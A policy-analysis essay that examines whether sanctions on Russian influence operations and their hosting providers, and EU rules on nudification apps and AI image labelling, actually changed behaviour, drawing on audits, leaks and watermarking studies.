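Sanctions should have stopped the SDA from buying advertisements on Facebook. *Influence by Design* tested whether they did, using thousands of internal documents leaked from the agency in 2024. Its three authors work for AI Forensics, Check First and Reset Tech, groups that investigate online platforms.

AI Forensics had already detected more than 8,000 Doppelganger advertisements on Facebook between August 2023 and October 2024, all after the EU listing. The leak included 452 cartoons that the agency's staff had made. To connect the agency to the advertisements, the researchers extracted pictures from 6,220 of them and compared the pictures with the cartoons, using software that recognises an image even after someone adds a border or compresses it. They found 76 of the cartoons in 360 advertisements. About two-thirds of the matched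 cartoons had appeared on Facebook within a week of their creation, and at least three on the same day.

The researchers calculated typical prices and click rates from 480 leaked screenshots of the page where advertisers see their costs and results. They applied these figures to the advertisements AI Forensics had found, and estimated that the agency's advertisements received more than 123,000 clicks in the EU after the 2023 listing and that Meta earned at least $338,000 from them.

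The cartoons are strong evidence that Meta sold advertising to a sanctioned company. The total is less certain, because the cartoons prove that the agency made 360 of the advertisements, but attributing the rest to it depends on AI Forensics having identified the campaign correctly. The screenshots may also be unrepresentative if staff took them to show their best results. On the other hand, the total may be too low, because the researchers looked only at France, Germany, Italy and Poland and counted only the advertisements they found.

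Meta had reported on Doppelganger since 2022, so it would struggle to argue that it had no reason for suspicion. It could argue more plausibly that it did not recognise particular advertisers, because the agency used anonymous accounts and random names. Meta does not seem to have checked the payer names that advertisers entered, some of which were a full stop, a single digit or the word "Fake". The leaked files do not show how the payments got past the sanctions.

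The $338,000 cannot have been Meta's motive, since the company takes in that much in about a minute. But such a small sum also gives Meta little commercial reason to improve its checks. A sanctions authority could give it one by fining it for accepting the advertisements, which would be much easier than collecting a fine from the SDA. American law clearly forbids an American company to accept money from a sanctioned company. The EU's ban on providing "economic resources" applies less clearly to selling advertising, although taking payment from frozen funds would probably violate the asset freeze.

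The same weakness helps commercial AI services. Indicator's *Meta ran 4,000 more ads for AI nudifiers* found 4,215 advertisements for 15 nudification services, many with false or meaningless names in the disclosures required by EU law. Disclosures for advertisements shown in Singapore and Taiwan were more accurate, so Meta can evidently collect better information. If it did so in Europe, both kinds of advertiser would find it harder to hide.

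### Hosts and websites that moved

Stark Industries Solutions was a web host registered in London in February 2022 and run by two Moldovan brothers. The EU sanctioned the company and the brothers on 20 May 2025 for helping Russian state-backed groups carry out cyberattacks and manipulate information. *One Step Ahead*, by the American security company Recorded Future, used public records of internet addresses to reconstruct what happened to the business.

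The move began before the sanctions. In April 2025 Stark transferred its Russian addresses to a Moscow company that had existed for about two months. On 8 May Radio Free Europe published the brothers' names from a leaked EU list. Five days later a new network registration appeared for PQ.Hosting, Stark's parent company, and Stark's main network soon moved to it. On 29 May, nine days after the listing, PQ.Hosting announced that it had ceased to exist and that a new brand had taken over its services. The brand's legal owner was WorkTitans, a Dutch company that presented itself as a recruitment firm. WorkTitans' name later disappeared from the brand's website.

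Recorded Future called the sanctions "largely ineffective" because the services continued without lasting disruption. It thought the EU had left a critical gap by not listing PQ.Hosting. EU guidance extends a freeze to companies that listed people own or control, so the freeze may have covered the brothers' other firms anyway. But a supplier that only checks names against the official list would have missed them.

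A year later, in May 2026, Dutch financial crime investigators arrested two men and seized more than 800 servers. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) had earlier identified them as the people who controlled WorkTitans. The Dutch authorities did not name the men or the companies, but The Record cites German and Dutch journalists who connected the case to Stark. The men have not been convicted, and some of the servers may have belonged to lawful customers.

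Stark's successor needed servers and connections in Western Europe, so it used a Dutch company. Dutch police could act against that company but not against the addresses that had moved to Moscow. The sanctions did not stop the business from moving, but they probably made it riskier for people in the EU to take it over.

Aeza, which had hosted Doppelganger, made a similar move. The journalists' organisation Correctiv and the digital rights group Qurium reported its connection to Doppelganger in July 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). The United States sanctioned Aeza, four of its executives and a British shell company on 1 July 2025 (European Pravda's *US imposes sanctions on Russian cyber group* (2025)). On 20 July, the security company Silent Push saw Aeza's IP addresses start moving to a company called Hypercore. In November, the United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore as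 a front for Aeza, according to Baker McKenzie's *US, UK and Australia Jointly Sanction Russian Cybercrime Service Providers*.

Britain sanctioned the news sites Euromore and Golos in December 2025 for hiding their connection to the Russian state. Both then stopped their regular operations but reappeared under new names, Euroview and Govorit, which Britain had identified and sanctioned by May 2026.

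| Target | First listing | What happened next | Following action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stark | 20 May 2025 (EU) | New brand within nine days | Dutch arrests after about a year |
| Aeza | 1 July 2025 (US) | Addresses began moving within 19 days | US and UK listed the front company after four more months |
| Euromore and Golos | December 2025 (UK) | Both stopped regular operations and replacements appeared | UK listed the replacements within about five months |

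In each case the operator moved much faster than the government. The EU listed Euromore only in April 2026, four months after Britain, and by then the site may already have stopped operating. Governments could shorten these delays by listing known affiliates at the same time and coordinating dates with their allies. They also need to keep the names secret until the assets are frozen, which the EU failed to do with Stark.

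### Output and real audience

To judge whether an intervention worked, a researcher needs to know at least how much the operation produced and how many real people saw it, before and after the intervention. The published figures seldom cover both output and audience.

| Operation | Output | Audience | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doppelganger on Facebook, August 2023 to October 2024 | More than 8,000 advertisements | About 123,000 clicks in the EU | Comparable figures from before the 2023 listing |
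| Pro-Russian advertisements before the 2024 European elections | 275 advertisements | 3.1 million accounts reached | How many people read or believed them |
| CGE in the 2024 American election | At least 100 websites | Not given by the Treasury | Readers, and any figures after the listing |
| Euromore and Golos | Regular operations stopped after the listing | Not given by the British government | Whether readers followed the replacements |

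The researchers also had about 500 Doppelganger advertisements from before the Digital Services Act took effect and more than 8,000 from afterwards. The Act gave researchers better access to advertising data, so the increase does not mean the campaign grew sixteenfold after the EU listed the agency. The figures do show that the listing did not end the advertising.

The second row comes from Check First's *Unchecked Political Ads*. Sixty-one advertisements in Italy accounted for almost half of the accounts reached, while 101 in France reached about 850,000 accounts. "Reached" means the advertisement appeared on someone's screen, perhaps for less than a second, and the total may count the same account more than once. The Doppelganger advertisements in the first row averaged only about 15 clicks each. A click shows more interest than a view, but some people must have clicked because they were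 annoyed or suspicious.

Likes and comments are even less reliable, because operators can buy them. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Latvia, bought fake comments on advertisements to test how many the platforms would allow. After three days, Instagram had 340% of the expected number, X about 25%, YouTube 21% and TikTok none.

Storm-1516 is harder to assess. It makes videos that accuse European politicians of corruption or misconduct, then spreads them through social media accounts and fake news sites. CGE coordinated support for the network, so the American listing of CGE in December 2024 should have affected it. Britain still described the network as active in May 2026, and the EU listed Bowes for amplifying it that November. The British account shows that the network survived, but not whether it shrank, because it gives no figures for videos or viewers.

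Donations can be better evidence of a real audience than views. Yurii Podoliaka, a military blogger on the EU's November list, raised more than 1 billion roubles ($12 million) for Russian forces, according to the EU. Donors are presumably real people who believe what he says. Most are probably in Russia, where a European asset freeze will not stop them from sending more.

The far-reaching Russian operation that OpenAI disrupted in October 2026 came more than three years after the EU first listed the SDA, so sanctions may not have reduced the overall audience for such operations. The low reach of other operations is not evidence that sanctions work, since most influence operations probably fail because few people are interested in what they post.

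### Whether pressure can work without deterring anyone

The Kremlin pays the SDA to operate in Europe, so European authorities cannot take away V, the income the agency would lose by stopping. The penalty they can collect is close to zero, and losing a host or advertising account does not stop the Kremlin from paying. Under the decision model, the agency should therefore carry on as long as the Kremlin is satisfied. A common argument also concludes that states cannot deter these operators, but for a slightly different reason, which is that the operators do not want to make money in the target country.

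Sanctions might even help the SDA satisfy its client. Leaked files show that the SDA closely followed press coverage and research on Doppelganger to judge how well the campaign was doing. A contractor whose advertisements get 15 clicks each may benefit from showing officials that the EU considers it a threat. A government can reduce this effect by publishing the operation's poor results along with the names of those sanctioned, and by not exaggerating the operation's influence.

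Pressure that doesn't deter an operation could still reduce the number of people it reaches. According to the figures for the SDA's advertisements, $338,000 bought 123,000 clicks, at about $2.75 each. If better identity checks forced the agency to keep buying new accounts and this doubled its cost per click, the same budget would buy about 61,500 clicks.

This only works if the budget stays the same. The British government estimates that the Kremlin spends about £1.3 billion a year on information manipulation. It does not explain the estimate, but even if the true figure were far lower, $338,000 would be trivial and the Kremlin could easily pay double. It might find it harder to replace experienced staff, trusted accounts or sites with regular readers, so pressure on those should do more good than making advertising slightly more expensive.

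There is some evidence that influence operations have become harder to run. CGE had to build its own server, Euromore and Golos had to start again under new names, and Aeza and Stark had to reorganise their networks. Doppelganger also stopped using its copies of news sites in its advertising and adopted less direct language, according to Bouchaud and colleagues, though it may have done so to avoid Meta's filters rather than because of sanctions. Evidence that audiences have shrunk is much weaker, because nobody has published good audience figures from before and after a sanctions listing.

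Organisations like the SDA, which has continued through more than three years of sanctions, seem impossible to deter. Pressure also seems to raise these operators' costs, but whether it reduces their reach enough to matter is still a guess.

### Commercial AI services

Some of this experience applies to commercial AI services. Like Stark and Aeza, a nudification site can prepare a new name and company before a government acts. But it is more vulnerable during a move than CGE, which could continue as long as the GRU covered the rent, because it needs customers to find it again and pay. A sanctions listing that made hosts and advertising platforms refuse its business would therefore directly reduce its income.

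Governments would first need a legal ground, and none of those used against CGE or the SDA fits a company that sells fake nudes to private customers and has no link to a hostile state. A legislature could create one, but sanctions would be a severe response to an ordinary breach of an AI content rule. A foreign developer that forgot to label its images could lose access to the banking system without a trial. Sanctions on a host are easier to justify when it knowingly protects many kinds of crime, and they would also affect any nudification sites it serves.

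Arrest is a more realistic threat to the owner of a commercial site than to a Russian official. The suspect in the American deepfake case was in Nice, and the two men in the Dutch case had businesses in the Netherlands. An owner who never leaves Russia or Belarus is less likely to be arrested. Police also need the conduct to be a crime in both countries, which is now common for publishing sexual deepfakes but less common for supplying the tool used to make them.

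By contrast, a commercial image generator may comply with labelling rules to keep its access to European customers, but an influence operation will not, because it has no customers to lose and a label would defeat its purpose.

Private firms that run influence operations for hire are in between. The French advertising agency and the Turkish technology company that Anthropic caught in 2026 presumably had several possible clients, ordinary bank accounts and offices that police could find. They do similar work to the SDA but have much more to lose, so the threat of a sanctions listing or prosecution could well be enough to deter them.

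## Measuring whether a rule has changed behaviour

A regulator can easily count its fines, blocks and takedowns, but these counts do not show whether fewer people use the banned tools. Finding out requires five measurements, ideally repeated for a year or more.

| Measurement | How to make it | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Can people in the country reach the service? | Open it from ordinary home and mobile connections | Believing in a withdrawal that never happened or that the provider has reversed |
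| Does the banned function still work? | Upload a test picture and record the result | Mistaking a warning or checkbox for compliance |
| How many local users remain? | Compare traffic or payments before and after | Counting sites when a few of them have most of the users |
| Where did the others go? | Follow new addresses, rival sites, apps and downloadable models | Treating people who switched as people who stopped |
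| What would have happened without the rule? | Compare countries or services that the rule does not cover | Crediting the rule with a change that had another cause |

The first two take about a day and show whether a provider has complied, but finding out whether its compliance made a difference takes months with the other three.

Testing what apps can do matters because their names and descriptions are unreliable. In November, Offlimits (2025) found no apps in the Apple and Google stores that were specifically for making nudes, and concluded that the stores had apparently banned them successfully. Two months later, the Tech Transparency Project tested what apps could do, including general photo editors, and found dozens that could at least partly undress a woman.

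The EU's ban on Russian state media shows why the number of users matters. *Holding the line*, an Institute for Strategic Dialogue report, measured visits to the banned sites three years after the ban began. It found that only one site had more than 50,000 monthly visitors in France and only five did in Germany, but three of those five had hundreds of thousands there. If internet providers blocked every site except those three, they could report near-total success while keeping much of the German audience within reach of the banned content. The report also found more than 49,000 posts on X in one month that linked to banned sites, so a study of the ban has to track links as well.

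### The first day of the EU ban

The audit of 2 December 2026 covered the first two measurements and provided a starting point for the third. Green members of the European Parliament commissioned it from the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation and the news site Indicator, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The Greens had campaigned for the ban and wanted quick enforcement, but anyone could check whether the sites were online.

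Nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were reachable from Germany and Italy on the morning of the audit. The audit did not cover the other 25 EU countries, where results could differ if a site blocks only some countries.

In the tests of the banned function that Mantzarlis reported, none of ten sites refused the AI-generated photograph on content grounds, eight began undressing it without payment, and six gave a free nude result. The two that did not begin without payment were not necessarily complying, since they may have required payment first. Grüne's *9 von 10 der größten Nudify-Plattformen trotz EU-Verbot weiter online* (2026), a press release from the Austrian Greens about the same analysis, gives five free results, not six. The difference hardly affects the conclusion, but anyone doing a follow-up audit would need to know which figure is right and when each test took place.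 If one of the ten most-visited sites was offline that morning, at least one test probably took place earlier or on a different site.

The October traffic figures, 6.3 million visits from the EU out of more than 38 million worldwide, are a baseline because they predate the ban. They count visits, not people or pictures, and one person may visit many times or leave without uploading anything. October is also an imperfect baseline because EU legislators had agreed the ban by July, so some owners may already have changed their sites or begun to prepare replacements. Traffic from the first half of 2026 would be a useful addition.

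The one site that appeared to have gone offline was governed by Estonian law. This would fit the idea that a provider within reach of European courts is more likely to obey, but one case is very weak evidence. The owner might have closed the site for another reason, moved it to a new address or had a technical fault. If each of the ten sites had a 5% chance of being down on any given day, there would be a 40% chance of finding at least one offline. The owner may not even be in Estonia, since the busy site registered in England and Belize also chose Estonian law.

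A test on the first day measures readiness, because no authority could have investigated a site, heard its owner and imposed a fine under a power it had received that morning. The Commission's guidelines on the ban were still a draft. Austria had not named an authority to enforce the ban, according to the Greens, and Ireland's AI Office was five months old. Germany was further ahead, as the Bundesnetzagentur had held the role since the summer and had received more than 40 new staff positions for its AI work, Köver reports.

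The audit is better evidence about voluntary compliance. The owners had known about the ban for more than four months, and at most one of the ten sites had closed or left the two countries by the time it began. Most owners evidently did not think the start date alone was a reason to leave.

The results could improve if authorities start acting against hosts and payment companies, or worsen if owners discover that nobody is pursuing them. Websites' initial response to the GDPR, for example, seems to have faded within months.

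### Estimating the ban's effect over a year

A second audit should test the same ten sites, to see what happened to them, and the ten most visited by then, to see whether others have replaced them. If all ten original sites had closed but the new leaders had as many European visitors, the ban would have done little more than change which sites Europeans visit.

To estimate what would have happened without the ban, a researcher could compare visits from the EU with visits from countries that have no new rule. Suppose that EU visits fall from 6.3 million in October 2026 to 4.5 million a year later, and visits from the comparison countries fall from 32 million to 28.8 million. (All the later figures here are invented, and for simplicity the comparison includes every country outside the EU.)

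1. EU visits fell by 29%.
2. Visits elsewhere fell by 10%, so something other than the ban was probably reducing them.
3. If EU visits had followed the same trend, they would have been about 5.7 million.
4. The actual figure is about 21% lower than that, which is the estimated effect of the ban.

This estimate depends heavily on VPN use. If the sites block Europeans, some will use a VPN and appear to be in another country. Suppose half a million of the visits counted as coming from elsewhere were made by Europeans. EU visits would then be 5 million and visits from elsewhere 28.3 million, and the estimated effect would fall from 21% to about 10%. Card companies could check for this error, because a VPN does not change the country of the bank that issued the card.

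The calculation could also understate the ban's effect. If the ban led an owner to close a site everywhere, visits from the comparison countries would fall too, and part of the ban's effect would be counted as the result of other causes. Britain and Australia are poor comparisons because both have acted against the same sites.

Comparing countries at a single point in time provides even weaker evidence. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, searched 160 websites for the names of 5,872 members of the EU's national parliaments and linked 138 women and nine men to deepfake pornography. Exposure was no lower in countries with a specific law on deepfakes. Shultz attributes this to poor enforcement, which may be right, but the comparison cannot show it. Countries may have passed such laws because they had a worse problem. The search could also find images older than the law, and Italy's offence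 was only nine months old at the time. Because the websites serve visitors from many countries, one country's law could also reduce exposure in its neighbours, which would hide its effect in the comparison.

### Misleading headline figures

Neither the fines imposed nor the amount paid measures whether a rule has changed behaviour, because a provider can pay a fine and carry on as before, or leave the country without paying. By October 2026, providers had paid only about 2% of the total amount Ofcom had imposed in fines under the Online Safety Act.

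Victim counts can mislead too. Shultz and colleagues linked 50 members of the European Parliament to sexual deepfakes, but found fake images still online for only eight. For 22 members, they found a page that put a link to a nudification tool next to the member's biography or portrait. Others appeared only in search results for material that was no longer online. These categories overlap, and all of them can distress the person named, but a government that wanted to know how many members had fake images online should use the figure of eight.

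Old search results can also lead researchers to underestimate what enforcement achieved. American authorities seized one deepfake site in June 2026, and nearly four months later its pages still appeared in search results for ten members. Counting only live pages would avoid this error, but it would miss that people searching for a politician still saw her name next to a description of fake pornography. Shultz and colleagues want regulators to measure success by how much abuse they prevent instead of how much material they remove. Prevention would be the better measure, but estimating it requires the kind of comparison described above.

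### How many image generators mark their output

Just as researchers can check compliance with a ban by trying the banned function, they can check compliance with a labelling rule by generating a picture and looking for the mark. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) did this with 50 widely used image generators more than a year before the EU's marking duty began. They read each service's documentation and searched its images for two main kinds of mark: metadata, which is stored in the file beside the picture, and invisible watermarks in the picture itself.

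They report that 19 of the 50 systems (38%) used machine-readable marks. Their detailed results show that five of those marked only some of the test images, so 14 systems (28%) marked images consistently.

| Type of generator | Systems tested | Mark found | Mark found in only some images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies using their own model | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Services using another company's model and naming it | 15 | 3 | 3 |
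| Models and apps on Hugging Face | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Services using a model under their own brand | 15 | 2 | 1 |

ChatGPT and a small phone app have equal weight in these figures. Since the largest companies usually marked their output, the share of all AI images with a mark was probably higher than 38%. However, someone who wanted an unmarked picture could choose from plenty of generators, and a developer's mark often disappeared when another company built an app on the developer's model.

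Visible labels were rarer. Nine systems put one on their pictures, but five of those let the user remove it, in some cases by paying. One reason a labelling rule may cost a provider money is that some customers pay to avoid the label.

Only three of the study's 40 systems outside Hugging Face had a provider based in the EU, far too few to show whether European providers behave differently from foreign ones. Because so few were based in the EU, its labelling rule depends heavily on companies abroad.

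In a newer test, reported in *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) made 17 images and videos with ten popular AI tools in September 2026, and 15 of the files (88%) carried a machine-readable mark. Nearly all of these tools came from companies with their own models. Eight of the ten companies of that kind had already used marks in 2025, and nine of ten did in the newer test, so the improvement is smaller than it appears. ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Adobe Firefly and Runway were in both studies and used marks both times.

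The two studies therefore provide almost no evidence that the rule has changed providers' behaviour. A better test would recheck the 31 generators that had no marks in 2025, and would do so after 2 December 2026, when the grace period for existing tools ended.

Researchers also have trouble proving that a mark is missing. In August 2026, Indicator found public detectors for only six of 13 AI companies, and fooled all but one of those detectors. If a company keeps its detector private, an outsider cannot tell an unmarked picture from one with a secret mark. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) points out that Article 50 of the AI Act does not require an independent audit of the marks or a shared test for them. Companies can therefore claim compliance that researchers often cannot check.

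### How many platforms show a label

Most people will never inspect a file for hidden marks, so they rely on the platform to read the mark and show a label. Researchers can test whether a platform does this by uploading marked files.

| Audit | Material uploaded | Instagram | TikTok | YouTube | Other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 516 posts | Not given | Only its own tool's videos | Not given | Pinterest 55% |
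| March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos | 14% | About a third | About half | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67% |
| September 2026 | 17 images and videos | 82% | 59% | 63% | X 41% |

Indicator conducted the first two audits. In the first, from October, platforms labelled 169 of the 516 posts, or 33%. The second, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, found that the result depended partly on how a file had been made and which device uploaded it. In the third, by Rijsbosch and colleagues, platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%.

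Instagram's apparent improvement is too large to be due only to different samples. The March audit used tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. In September it labelled all five files from those companies, though five is a small number.

The cause of the improvement is harder to establish. The AI Act's labelling duties began in August, between the two audits, but they do not bind platforms that only carry AI content. The Digital Services Act only suggests labels as one way for large platforms to reduce risks. Every platform except Instagram had improved between October and March, before the duties began, and YouTube introduced a new detection system in May. Anyone who simply compared 2025 with late 2026 would credit the AI Act with all of the improvement.

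Tests in which researchers upload their own posts also overstate how well platforms label AI content. Rijsbosch and colleagues searched for real posts using words such as "war", "police" and "Trump", and examined a sample of 400 by hand. They identified 43 as deepfakes, of which only 14 (33%) had a platform label. The people who posted them may have used tools that add no marks, or removed the marks first. Platforms also strip most marks from the files they publish, so someone who downloads a video and posts it elsewhere may unknowingly post an unmarked copy.

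The 33% figure is also uncertain because nobody can be sure of finding every deepfake. Five posts carried an AI label although the researchers had found no clear sign of AI in them. AI Forensics earlier found that Instagram labelled 23% of AI content in top search results, but that figure is based on only 13 posts.

Counting labels alone would be a worse measure. In the full collection of 10,722 posts, newer ones were more likely to have a label, but this could mean that platforms were detecting more AI content or that people were posting more of it. Some labels are also hard to find. Instagram showed only 60% of its AI labels directly on the post, and viewers had to open the description to see the rest.

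A platform could score 100% in an audit of AI images by labelling every realistic picture, so the audit should include real photographs as well. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) examined the policies of 40 platforms and found 13 that said they label AI content automatically. Only two offered an appeal for people whose own work had been labelled as AI by mistake.

### Chinese tools under China's rules

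Three of the ten tools in the September test were Chinese: CapCut, Kling and HappyHorse. All five of their files had a machine-readable mark and a visible watermark, the combination that China's labelling measures require. Of the 12 files from the other tools, ten had a machine-readable mark but only three had a visible watermark.

This looks like global compliance with a Chinese rule, since the researchers worked at European universities and the tools still marked their files. The metadata from Kling and HappyHorse used the "AIGC" tag (for AI-generated content) that China's technical standard prescribes. But the visible watermark could be ordinary advertising, as many free services put their logo on pictures. Comparing these files with ones from before September 2025, when the measures took effect, would help only a little. China had already required labels on some synthetic media since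 January 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), so the earlier files would not show what the companies did without a rule.

The platforms labelled nine of the 18 uploads from Chinese tools (50%) and 27 of the 41 others (66%). The whole gap comes from X, which labelled none of the Chinese files. The other three platforms labelled 69% of each group, so the gap does not show that platforms in general recognise foreign marks less well. The platforms labelled one of seven Kling uploads and three of four HappyHorse uploads, although both tools used the same tag. With so few files, that difference could be chance.

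These results concern Chinese tools on platforms that Europeans use. To judge how well China's rules work at home, researchers would have to repeat the test on Chinese platforms, with files from both Chinese and foreign tools.

Even a high compliance score would not prove that the rules were responsible. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used 2,303 questions to test 20 language models against China's content rules, which cover much more than labels. Foreign models also scored highly, presumably because developers everywhere train their models to refuse many of the same requests. The main differences seemed to be in questions related to ideology. Answers to those questions are better evidence of the effect of Chinese law, because a foreign developer has little other reason to follow the Chinese government's line.
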